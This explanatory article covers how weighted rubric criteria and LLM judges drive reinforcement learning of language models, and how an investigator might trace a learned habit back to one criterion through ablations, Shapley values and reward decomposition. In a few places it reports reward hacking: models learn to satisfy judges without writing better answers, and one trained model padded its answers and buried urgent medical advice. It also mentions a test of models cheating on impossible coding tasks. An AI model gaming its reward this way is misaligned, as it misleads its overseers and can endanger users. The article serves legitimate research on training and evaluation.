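# Tracing an AI Model's Behavior to Rubric Criteria and Expert Judgments

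## How do rubrics and expert judgments shape a model's behavior?

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring the answers to a prompt. Each criterion states one thing an answer should or should not do. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and AI developers now use them to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. During training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a second language model (the judge) decides which criteria each answer meets. The training software then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored high. Physicians, lawyers and other specialists write some of the criteria, and models write others, often working from something an expert wrote.

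So when a finished model has an odd or harmful habit, the cause might be one line in one rubric, or the shared outlook of the experts who wrote a batch of rubrics. To find out, an investigator has to trace the training process backwards. The investigator also has to measure the habit, so a behavior here means a rate over a fixed set of prompts, such as the share of 500 chest-pain questions on which the model advises urgent care.

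### Why developers moved from crowd ratings to rubrics

A language model starts by learning to predict text. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) at this stage, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, receives a number (the reward), and is adjusted to make higher-reward answers more likely.

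For mathematics and code, a simple program can compute the score by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. No such program exists for scoring answers to a question about chest pain. For such tasks, developers long relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare pairs of answers and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Wolfe lists three drawbacks in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*: the method needs a great many comparisons, the reward model can learn to favor length or formatting, and developers lose control over individual standards because raters give only an overall preference. A rater's choice doesn't show whether the reason was accuracy, warmth or formatting.

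A rubric puts the reasons for a grade in writing, which is why tracing a behavior to its source looks feasible. Deployed models already depend on rubrics. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* describes dropping the conventional reward model and using rubric-guided training data and a model that acts as its own judge. Human experts use rubrics too. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, which recruits specialists to train AI systems, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 by its own count. They grade AI work against detailed rubrics, and Mercor's website gives an average rate of $86 an hour.

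### From a criterion to a reward

Suppose a user writes that their chest hurts and asks what to do. The rubric for this prompt has two criteria. Criterion A is "advises urgent care" and has weight 2. Criterion B is "asks about medication" and has weight 1.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts write rubric criteria at the data company Surge AI. A domain expert drafts the prompt and a reference answer, then writes 10 to 40 criteria against that answer. A second expert reviews them, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. The first expert also tests each criterion on the judge before training. They grade the reference answer by hand and check that the judge gives the same verdict, then edit the answer to reverse the correct verdict and check that the judge's verdict changes too. A criterion that a poem should "avoid alliteration" failed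 because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration, and the fix was to specify repeated stressed consonants. The criteria used in training are therefore a compromise between what the expert meant and what the judge could apply.

Other projects are larger. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, has 48,562 physician-written criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten each. In *PRBench* (2025), a set of finance and law tasks, experts gave every criterion a nonzero whole-number weight from −10 to 10. Independent experts then checked whether each criterion was valid, and agreement was 93.9%. Agreement on validity is easier to reach than agreement on weights, since an expert can accept a criterion as valid without thinking it deserves a weight of 8.

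Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, used a large model instead of people to write the rubrics. It turned roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions with 5 to 10 criteria each, and a smaller model served as judge. Using a smaller model as judge saves money because a developer pays for writing a rubric once but pays for judging at every step of training. A criterion can also come from a more general rule. Some developers have a constitution, a list of principles for all prompts, and Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a rubric as the same kind of list made specific to one prompt.

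The judge then gives a verdict, which is its decision on one criterion for one answer. HealthBench uses a separate call to the judge for each criterion. The judge's instructions, reprinted in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), contain the conversation and the criterion, and the judge returns its decision with a short explanation. Criteria with negative points are easy to misread, because "true" means that the answer did the undesirable thing. The choice of judge also affects scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges, changing nothing else, and the scores varied substantially.

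In the simplest version, the reward is the share of the available weight that the answer earned:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. An answer that advises urgent care but does not ask about medication scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 3, or 2/3. When some weights are negative, a common variant divides by the total of the positive weights only, as in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026). A bad enough answer can then score below zero. If the only criterion is "the final answer is correct", the formula gives the ordinary pass-or-fail reward for mathematics.

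The rubric may supply only part of the reward. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, the rubric counts for half of the reward, format and citation quality for a fifth each, and use of the search tool for the remaining tenth. An agent trained this way could learn to cite too much without any rubric criterion having caused it.

### From a reward to a changed model

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's advantage:

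advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Say the model writes four answers to the chest-pain question. Their rewards average 1/2, with a standard deviation of about 0.373.

| Answer | A: advises urgent care (weight 2) | B: asks about medication (weight 1) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
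| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens in answers 1 and 2 and lower the probability of those in answers 3 and 4, more strongly where the advantage is larger. It also limits how far a single update can go and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

An answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. Answer 2 gets 0.45 in this group, but with the same verdicts it would get −1.73 if the other three answers had each earned the full reward. Part of that drop comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when answers score alike. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this effect as a bias of the method. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.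 The experts Mehta and colleagues describe therefore tune each task so that models succeed only some of the time.

In GRPO's basic form, every token in an answer also gets the same advantage. If answer 1 opens with an apology, the update reinforces the apology as much as the advice to call an ambulance, even though no criterion mentions apologies. Over thousands of groups, this effect should roughly cancel out if apologies are equally common in good and bad answers, but not if they tend to accompany the advice to seek care. Conversely, answer 3 did ask about medication, but this update makes that question less likely because the answer failed criterion A.

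By this stage the calculation no longer includes the individual verdicts. In Bhattarai and colleagues' main experiment, each step involved 64 prompts with 32 answers each. At 5 to 10 criteria per prompt, that makes some 10,000 to 20,000 scores on single criteria, but the optimizer receives only 2,048 numbers, one per answer. Different verdicts can produce the same number. If A and B had equal weight, answers 2 and 3 would both earn 1/2, and the rewards alone would not show which of them had advised urgent care. The developer can split the reward up by criterion again only if they kept the verdicts.

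### Does training on rubrics work?

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The paper came from Scale AI, another data company, and appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers and had OpenAI models turn each reference answer into a rubric, instructing them to write 7 to 20 criteria.

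The criteria fall into four categories. An essential criterion covers a fact or safety check without which the answer fails. An important one covers key reasoning or completeness, an optional one is a welcome extra, and a pitfall concerns a common mistake. When Gunjal and colleagues added up separate verdicts on the criteria, they weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. They report phrasing pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so that an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. The rubric-writing prompt in their appendix uses the opposite form, with weights of −1 or −2, so anyone tracing a pitfall criterion would have to check which wording the judge saw.

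One of their medical prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends about 150 for safety. The rubric includes an essential criterion that the response recommend about 150. Any expert judgment in that criterion came from the reference answer, not from the model that wrote the criterion.

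The judge scored answers in one of two ways. In separate scoring, it gave a verdict on each criterion, and the formula above added them up. In holistic scoring, it read the whole rubric and gave the answer one rating from 1 to 10. Holistic scoring did better overall, and Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle, though easier to interpret. This makes tracing harder because the better-performing method produces no verdicts on individual criteria.

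Compared with a baseline judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, the best rubric method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from answers fitted to that particular judge. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but harder to attribute to such fitting, because scoring a multiple-choice test takes no rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

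Training on rubrics also changes how a model handles prompts that no rubric covered. Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 prompts with expert-written criteria. Its average rate of meeting criteria rose by 15.5 percentage points on held-out prompts of the same kind, and its scores rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests of instruction-following. This helps developers, but investigators may find that the criterion behind a behavior was written for a very different prompt from those where the behavior appears.

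### Other ways in for expert judgment

Experts also write example answers, which the model learns to imitate in supervised fine-tuning. They choose the better of two answers, and these preferences are used to train either a reward model or, in direct preference optimization, the model itself. The judge can also compare the model's answers with experts' reference answers, even when nobody has turned those references into criteria.

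Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the expert's own words, while rubric training uses the model's own answers. A rubric criterion affects only how much the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each answer. *DeepSeekMath* writes both methods as one formula, with a coefficient for this adjustment that is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning and varies with the reward in GRPO.

Gunjal and colleagues compared several of the routes by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on material from about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing it on 1,000 others. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that a HealthBench score averages the rubric scores of all conversations, so each conversation counts equally regardless of how many criteria it has.

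| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, imitated in supervised fine-tuning | 20.4% |
| Judge's 1–10 rating, no expert material | 23.9% |
| Judge's 1–10 rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Imitating experts gave the worst results. Reference answers added 7.8 points when the judge rated answers against them, and 3.9 points when the model that wrote the rubrics worked from them. In Gunjal and colleagues' table, the weakest rubric method beat rating against a reference answer by only 0.3 points, though they write that even this method "significantly surpasses" such rating. They call human-written and reference-based rubrics comparable, which seems right for a difference of 1.1 points on one small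 model. In a related experiment, removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the importance an author assigns to a criterion may be a poor guide to its effect on the model.

A released model has usually been trained through several of these routes. DeepSeek first trains specialist models with fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning that uses rubrics. The final V4 models are then trained to imitate the specialists, a process called distillation, so a verdict on a specialist's answer affects the public model only indirectly.

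### The links a trace must cross

Imagine that the finished model sends nearly everyone with a sore chest to the emergency room, including people who have plainly pulled a muscle. Criterion A is an obvious suspect. To make the charge stick, an investigator would have to work back through these links:

1. From the behavior to the training examples. Some of the model's own sampled answers, out of perhaps millions, strengthened the habit. The text from pre-training, the experts' example answers and the preference pairs are all rival explanations.
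2. From the training examples to the verdicts. Each answer's advantage came from a sum of verdicts and a comparison with its group, so a high advantage does not by itself point to A.
3. From the verdicts to the criterion's text. The judge may have read "urgent care" more broadly than the text warrants, or may have applied an earlier version of it.
4. From the text to its author. A physician may have written A, or a model may have drawn it from a physician's reference answer, or from a reference answer that another model wrote.

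A lineage record is a log that links each criterion to its author, its wording in each version, the judge that applied it and the verdicts that judge gave. A developer that kept one can look up any of these, but can't use it to determine what the model would have done if it had been trained without a particular criterion.

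## What would show that one criterion caused a behavior?

To show that criterion A caused a behavior, an investigator would have to train the model again without A, leave everything else as it was, and measure the behavior in both models. The effect of A is the difference between the two rates:

effect of A = rate after training with A − rate after training without A

The claim that one criterion caused a behavior is counterfactual, meaning that it compares what happened with what would have happened without that criterion. A second training run with the criterion removed can test the claim. Machine-learning researchers call this an ablation, and they also use retraining to check methods that need less compute to trace a behavior to its data.

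A milder version of the chest-pain model might send 11% of people with a plainly pulled muscle to the emergency room. If a model trained without A sends 10% of them, A has an effect of 1 percentage point. Both figures have to be averages over several training runs, because the model samples its answers at random during training, so two runs with identical settings can produce noticeably different models.

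"Everything else" includes the starting model, the prompts, the other criteria, the judge, the formula that turns verdicts into a reward, and the number of training steps. The effect of A is always relative to that setting, so the same criterion could have no effect in a different rubric or a large effect under a different judge.

### Removing, rewording and reweighting

Removing criterion A shows whether the behavior would have appeared without it. An investigator may care more about whether better wording would have avoided the problem, or whether A had too much weight. Testing those possibilities requires separate experiments, because removing A, rewording it and reducing its weight each change training in different ways.

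The table below uses the four answers from the earlier example. Answers 1 and 2 advise urgent care (criterion A), and answers 1 and 3 ask about medication (criterion B). The last column broadens A to "advises urgent care or lists the warning signs that would call for it", which answer 3 also meets because it lists those signs. The numbers are advantages, so a positive number means training makes the answer more likely.

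| Answer | Original rubric | A removed | A's weight cut from 2 to 1 | A reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −0.45 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| 4 | −1.34 | −1.00 | −1.41 | −1.63 |

With A removed, training discourages answer 2, although the investigator only meant to stop rewarding the advice to seek care. This happens because the ranking now depends only on B, which answer 2 fails. An ablation therefore measures the combined effect of removing A and giving the other criteria more influence. These advantages are also for only one group at one step. As the two models diverge, they write different answers, and the differences build up over hundreds of steps.

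An investigator can remove a criterion by deleting it or by setting its weight to zero. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, prove that dividing the reward by the total weight does not change GRPO's advantages if every answer in the group faces the same criteria. Both methods therefore give the same advantages if the verdicts on the other criteria stay the same. But many judges read the whole rubric in one call, so deleting one criterion could change the verdicts on others. Keeping the criterion in the rubric with a weight of zero avoids this. The *Rubric Dropout* result also assumes that the rubric supplies the whole reward. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, where it supplies half, rescaling the rubric score would change its influence relative to citations and format.

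### A tendency and a single answer

The definition applies to a rate, so we can learn little from it about any one answer. Suppose 11% of answers to pulled-muscle questions recommend the emergency room, and the figure would have been 2% if the rubric had never mentioned urgent care. Out of every 11 answers that recommend it, about 9 are due to the rubric's mention of urgent care. We can't tell from an answer's text whether it is one of those 9 or one of the 2 that would have occurred anyway.

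Even "9 out of 11" is correct only if the criteria never prevented a needless referral, and the two rates alone don't show whether that's true. The criteria might have prevented needless referrals for some users, say by making the model ask more questions. In that case, they caused more than 9.

An investigator with both models can get somewhat closer to explaining a single answer by putting the same user's question to each model a few hundred times. If one model recommends the emergency room in 90% of its answers and the other in 5%, the criteria very probably account for what this user was told. But the experiment only measures how often each model gives that recommendation for one prompt. It can't establish for certain what caused the answer in one conversation, which matters if someone wants to assign blame for it.

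### When two criteria do the same job

Suppose the rubric also has a criterion C, "tells the user when to call an ambulance", which encourages much the same advice as A. The investigator trains models with every combination and gets these rates of needless referral:

| Criteria in the rubric | Rate |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor C | 2% |
| A only | 10% |
| C only | 10% |
| Both | 11% |

Removing either A or C from the full rubric lowers the rate by 1 point. An investigator who tested only one removal at a time would conclude that neither matters much, and would account for only 2 of the 9 points that the pair adds. Adding each line separately to the empty rubric overstates their combined effect, since each adds 8 points alone, for a total of 16. The interaction between A and C is the 9 points they add together minus this 16, or −7 (11 − 10 − 10 + 2). An interaction is negative when criteria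 overlap and positive when each makes the other more effective.

Criteria in real rubrics often overlap. Yang and colleagues print a 16-criterion rubric for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers. An automatic comparison of the criteria's wording sorts all 16 into five groups of related requirements. Three criteria concern the upper age limit: one rewards the answer for noting that the injury is uncommon after age 5, another for explaining why, and the third for giving that fact its own titled section. If any one of them were deleted, the other two would still reward nearly the same sentence.

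Yang and colleagues also measured how much this affects the reward. Using saved verdicts for 8 science prompts with 16 answers each, they dropped about half of the criteria at random and compared the resulting rewards with the full ones. This removed about 20% of the variation in reward between answers, whereas it would have removed half if the criteria had been unrelated. Eight prompts is a small sample, but the direction of the result is what readers of these rubrics would expect.

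A standard way to divide credit among overlapping causes is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a coalition's winnings among its members. A's Shapley value is the average change in the rate when A is added to the rubric, taken over every order in which the criteria could be added one at a time. With two criteria, there are two orders. A adds 8 points if it comes first and 1 point if it comes second, so its value is 4.5. C's value is also 4.5, and the two values add up to the full 9 points.

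For n criteria, let v(S) be the rate after training with the set S. The value of criterion i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of criteria in S. The values always add up to the total change. Interchangeable criteria get equal shares, and a criterion that never changes the rate gets zero. Shapley proved that, once one also requires the values from two separate problems to add, no other rule has these properties.

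The value depends on the baseline, meaning what replaces the missing criteria. The example assumed that A and C were removed, the rest of the rubric stayed, and the rate fell to 2%. But a physician who had not written A would probably have written something else, such as "advises care suited to the symptoms". If two milder criteria of that kind gave a rate of 6%, only 5 percentage points would be left to divide, and A's share would be 2.5. If the baseline were the untrained model, the value would also include the effects of every other part of training. The formula does not specify a baseline, so whoever applies it has to decide what the author should be compared with.

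A Shapley value also doesn't predict what a repair will do. If a developer deletes A because its share is 4.5 points, the rate will fall by only 1 point. The four rates in the table are more useful for fixing the model than any single number derived from them. However, the number of combinations doubles with each added criterion, so 10 criteria need 1,024 training conditions and 30 need more than a billion. Sampling some of the orders in which criteria can be added gives an estimate of the Shapley values, but each sampled step still needs trained models.

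### What ablations have found

The most detailed ablations so far concern medical answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts with roughly 30 criteria each. The model's score on HealthBench's criteria for individual prompts rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The appropriateness score is based on a separate set of physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right and states it clearly.

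The trained model wrote four times as much as it had before training and buried the important advice. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that any emergency referral not be lost in a wordy answer.

The researchers then changed the reward in various ways and retrained the model three times for each change. The figures after ± are standard deviations across those three runs.

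| Reward used in training | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Criteria scored separately and added up | 26.0 ± 2.2 |
| The same, with new weights | 25.3 ± 1.5 |
| The same wording, in groups where every criterion must hold | 34.9 ± 3.6 |
| The same wording, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 ± 0.1 |
| Criteria merged and rewritten into two to five broad ones | 36.8 ± 2.7 |
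| Criteria added up, plus one new criterion | 34.2 ± 0.5 |
| Merged criteria, plus one new criterion | 43.1 ± 2.4 |

Changing the weights of the criteria made no difference; the model still buried its advice. The researchers tripled the weight of the criteria they had tagged as critical, gave formatting lines and duplicates a weight of zero, and turned lines about needless tests into penalties. Nearly a fifth of the criteria got a weight of zero, which amounts to removing them. The result is decent evidence that the formatting lines and duplicates weren't the main cause, but it isn't conclusive, because the experiment changed several things at once and their effects could have cancelled out.

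Grouping the criteria had a large effect, even though nobody added, deleted or reworded any of them. When the reward is a sum, a reminder to stay hydrated can make up for a missed decision about urgent care, but not when all the criteria in a group must hold. So 8.9 points of the damage came from how the formula combined the criteria, and an investigator who checked the rubric for a bad criterion would not have found the cause.

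Merging the criteria changed both their grouping and their wording, and it added a sentence to each new criterion about what would make an answer fail. This scored only 1.9 points higher than grouping the original text, a difference well within the noise. In a cleaner test of wording, which used science questions and a different four-part score, the researchers rewrote each criterion one for one and kept the weights and the sum. Two training runs gained 2.1 and 1.6 points, with margins of error that include zero, while the full merging method gained 7.5.

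Only one of the paper's experiments changes a single criterion. The researchers added the same line to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose by 8.2 points when criteria were summed and by 6.3 when they were merged, and all three runs with the new line scored higher than all three without it. This is the clearest demonstration available that one criterion can change a trained model's behavior.

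The line was far from typical, though. It appeared in every rubric, with the average weight of a merged criterion. In a rubric about a car accident, which has 32 criteria merged into four groups and a total weight of 233, the line's weight would have been about 58. The original criteria that the paper quotes from that rubric have weights of 7 to 10. The researchers left the line out of their proposed method because it covers nearly the same thing that the physicians' criteria measure.

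Retraining can show that a criterion changed a behavior without showing that the model learned what the criterion asks for, and in this case the model may not have. The training judge marked the criterion unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. Padding those answers with terms from the rubric raised that share to 81.7%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%, so in practice the criterion mostly penalized padding. A stronger model checked a sample of the "unmet" verdicts on the untrained model's answers and found 52.0% of them unwarranted.

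These experiments also form a small version of the table for A and C. The new criterion alone added 8.2 points, merging alone added 10.8, and the two together added 17.1. That is 1.9 points less than the sum of the separate effects, which suggests slight overlap. But with three runs per condition, the standard error of this difference is about 2.5 points, so the true interaction could easily be zero.

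The result also depends on which judge makes the final measurement. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced all the scores above, which showed that ordinary rubric training lowered the model's appropriateness by 28.1 points. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the drop was 8.2 points. Anyone claiming that a criterion caused a behavior needs to name the judge that measured it.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines where useful criteria come from. A small student model learns mathematics from a teacher, GPT-5.2. For each problem, the teacher compares four of its own answers with the student's current attempts, writes 4 to 12 criteria that reflect the difference, and judges the attempts against them. The researchers varied the material the teacher saw when it wrote the criteria, and tested the students on a 30-problem competition, sampling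 16 answers per problem.

| Material for writing the criteria | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 60.79% |
| The problem and the teacher's answers | 61.39% |
| The problem and the student's attempts | 62.25% |
| All of these | 65.02% |

The teacher's answers added 0.60 points and the student's attempts added 1.46, which would bring the total to 62.85% if the effects simply added. The full system beat that by 2.17 points, which Hong and colleagues attribute to synergy. They suggest that the teacher's answers show what good work looks like and the student's attempts show what is missing, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. If the 480 answers behind each score were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the 2.17-point excess would have a larger one because it combines four scores. The real sampling error is probably smaller, because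 some problems are nearly always answered correctly and others nearly always incorrectly, but Hong and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They also wrote the rubrics in the first two rows once, before training, so some of the gain may come from fresh criteria.

A second set of results from the same system shows that removing one thing at a time can mislead. With one teacher answer instead of four, the score fell by 17.9 points, to 47.08%, but with none it fell by only 2.8 points. A single answer seems to have been worse than none, perhaps because the criteria then required that answer's method. Anyone who saw only the 17.9-point drop would greatly overestimate how much the teacher's answers contribute.

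Hong and colleagues tested sources of criteria, not individual criteria. The full system has hardly any fixed criteria to test, because the teacher model writes new ones from the student's latest attempts throughout training. Removing a criterion from such a system would mean changing the teacher's instructions.

The largest ablations come from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for its trait. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health than a model trained on standard data with the same amount of computing.

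They then varied the subject matter of the 5%. A model whose 5% came entirely from health conversations improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. On one test, which gives the model impossible coding tasks and checks whether it cheats, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Jagadeesh and colleagues write on OpenAI's research blog that this result surprised them at first. A model trained without any health or science conversations in the 5% still improved on health tests, including tests with physician-written rubrics.

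Tracing faces the same problem here as with A and C, but at the scale of whole subjects. Health conversations can improve behavior in other fields, and vice versa. If an investigator removed every health criterion and saw no change in the model's medical answers, they could not conclude that those criteria had no effect, since the remaining data may produce the same behavior.

In another experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues separated the effect of the criteria from that of the prompts by keeping the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. None of the ten tests they checked improved significantly, whereas the trait-based reward had improved seven of them, so the prompts alone were not enough. But this control replaces all the criteria at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any single criterion. The published error bars also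 reflect differences between test answers, not between training runs.

### How many training runs would it take?

Chance differences between runs set the price of an experiment. If σ is the standard deviation of the behavior's rate between identical runs and δ is the effect to detect, the usual approximation for the number of runs per condition is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With a standard deviation of 1 point and an effect of 0.5 points, n = 2 × 7.85 × 1 / 0.25, or about 63 runs with the criterion and 63 without.

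A standard deviation of 1 point may be too low. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* it was 2.2 points for summed criteria and 3.6 for grouped ones, although three runs give only a rough estimate. The table shows how many runs each condition needs.

| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 0.5 points | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 63 | 16 | 4 |
| 2.2 | 304 | 76 | 19 |
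| 3.6 | 814 | 204 | 51 |

Yang and colleagues' results show the problem with using fewer runs. Two of their runs with identical settings scored 23.1 and 26.2 on a medical test. They had repeated runs for only one comparison, between two versions of their method. The newer version scored 2.8 points higher in the pair of runs they tabulate and 1.1 points lower in the other pair. Nearly all their other results rest on a single run per setting.

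In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, using the same random seed for both conditions did not reduce the noise. Merging the criteria improved appropriateness by 15.5, 7.7 and 9.4 points on the three seeds, and those differences vary about as much as differences between unmatched runs would.

Hong and colleagues put the model fees for one training run of their small student model at about $1,500, not counting hardware. At that price, the 126 runs needed to test one criterion on a small model would cost $189,000. Testing each of 30 criteria against a shared set of 63 control runs would take 1,953 runs and cost about $2.9 million. Even then, if no criterion had any effect, one or two of the 30 would look significant by chance.

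An investigator may be able to stop each training run early if the behavior appears early. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most of the fall in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 training steps, from 55.8 to 35.9 on a sample of prompts, so runs studying a behavior like this could stop after a sixth of the training. Runs this short would miss habits that emerge late.

The small expected effect of an ordinary criterion is a bigger obstacle than the price of a run. That paper's medical training used 300 steps of 64 prompts with 8 answers each, or 153,600 answers. A criterion in one prompt's rubric affects 8 answers each time that prompt comes up. Its effect on a general behavior is almost certainly far below half a point, and no realistic number of runs would reveal it. Retraining can test criteria that recur across many rubrics, groups of similar criteria, or a single criterion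 with an unusually large weight.

### Could random dropping double as an experiment?

Yang and colleagues developed Rubric Dropout for a different purpose, to make it harder for a model to satisfy the judge without writing better answers. Models learn to do this when they train for long enough on fixed criteria. Each time a prompt comes up, the software randomly leaves out some of its rubric's criteria, typically 30% to 50%, and scores all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria. The judge still gives a verdict on every criterion, so the developer can save the full set without running the judge again. For an 8-billion-parameter model, leaving out half of the criteria raised the score from a stronger, independent judge by 2.0 points on medical questions and 7.0 on science questions.

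This looks a lot like a randomized trial, in which chance determines when each criterion counts. Yang and colleagues do not propose using it that way, so what follows is an inference from their design.

As it stands, the method would reveal little about the finished model. In the chest-pain example, answer 2 meets A and fails B. Before the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, A contributes +1 to the answer's advantage and B contributes −0.5, for a total of +0.5. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, the four equally likely totals are +0.5, +1, −0.5 and 0. Their average is +0.25, half the original total. Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, random dropping shrinks every criterion's contribution by the same factor on average. The criteria therefore keep their relative influence, and the run produces a single model shaped by all of them, with no second model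 trained without A for comparison.

The investigator could instead look for short-term effects by testing the model often and checking whether the behavior grows faster after steps in which A counted. This won't work for a criterion that belongs to one prompt, because the criterion comes up only once or twice in a run. It might work for a line that recurs in thousands of rubrics, if the software dropped that line from all of them at once for a few dozen steps at a time.

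A more promising change is to draw the random selection once per run and keep it until the end, so that each run trains on its own random half of the criteria. After 126 runs, each criterion would have been present in about 63 and absent from the rest, so the same runs could test all of them. The number of runs needed would no longer multiply with the number of criteria, though the criteria's combined effects would add some noise. In the example of A and C, this design would estimate A's effect as 4.5 points, the average of 8 (without C) and 1 (with C). That equals the Shapley value here, but with three or more criteria the Shapley value weights the combinations differently, so the two estimates can differ.

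An experiment would have to drop near-duplicate criteria together. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has an even chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears in only one run out of eight. Yang and colleagues group criteria with similar wording and drop each group as a unit, and an experiment could reuse their groups.

Randomly dropping criteria could also suppress the behavior under investigation. It is meant to stop the model from exploiting criteria that are always present, so a habit that arose from such exploitation may never develop under the original version of the method. Fixing the selection for a whole run avoids that problem, but a model trained on half a rubric may behave differently from one trained on all of it. Yang and colleagues found that dropping 60% of the criteria at each step did slightly worse than dropping none. An investigator could stay closer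 to the real rubric by leaving out only a tenth of the criteria in each run. Each criterion would then be absent from far fewer runs, so matching the precision of the 126-run design would take about 350 runs, or some $525,000 at Hong and colleagues' price.

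## Can the effect of each criterion be read from the training rewards?

A developer that saved its judge's verdict on each criterion for every training answer can calculate exactly how much each criterion added to each answer's advantage. With a further approximation, it can estimate how strongly each criterion pushed the model towards a trait, even one the rubric never mentions. These estimates cost very little compared with the $189,000 it might take to test one criterion by retraining. But they can't replace retraining, because a criterion can account for most of the push towards a trait even if removing that criterion would leave the push just as strong.

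### Splitting the advantage by criterion

The reward is a weighted sum of verdicts, and the algorithm turns it into an advantage by subtracting the group's average. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the algorithm could just as well subtract each criterion's average separately. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, use this to write an answer's advantage as a sum of contributions, one per criterion:

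contribution of criterion j = wⱼ × (cⱼ − average of cⱼ in the group) / total positive weight

In the chest-pain group, half of the answers advise urgent care (criterion A, weight 2) and half ask about medication (criterion B, weight 1). An answer that meets A therefore gains 2 × (1 − 1/2) / 3, or 1/3, and an answer that fails A loses 1/3. The gain or loss for B is 1/6.

| Answer | From A | From B | Total |
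|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1/3 | +1/6 | +1/2 |
| 2 | +1/3 | −1/6 | +1/6 |
| 3 | −1/3 | +1/6 | −1/6 |
| 4 | −1/3 | −1/6 | −1/2 |

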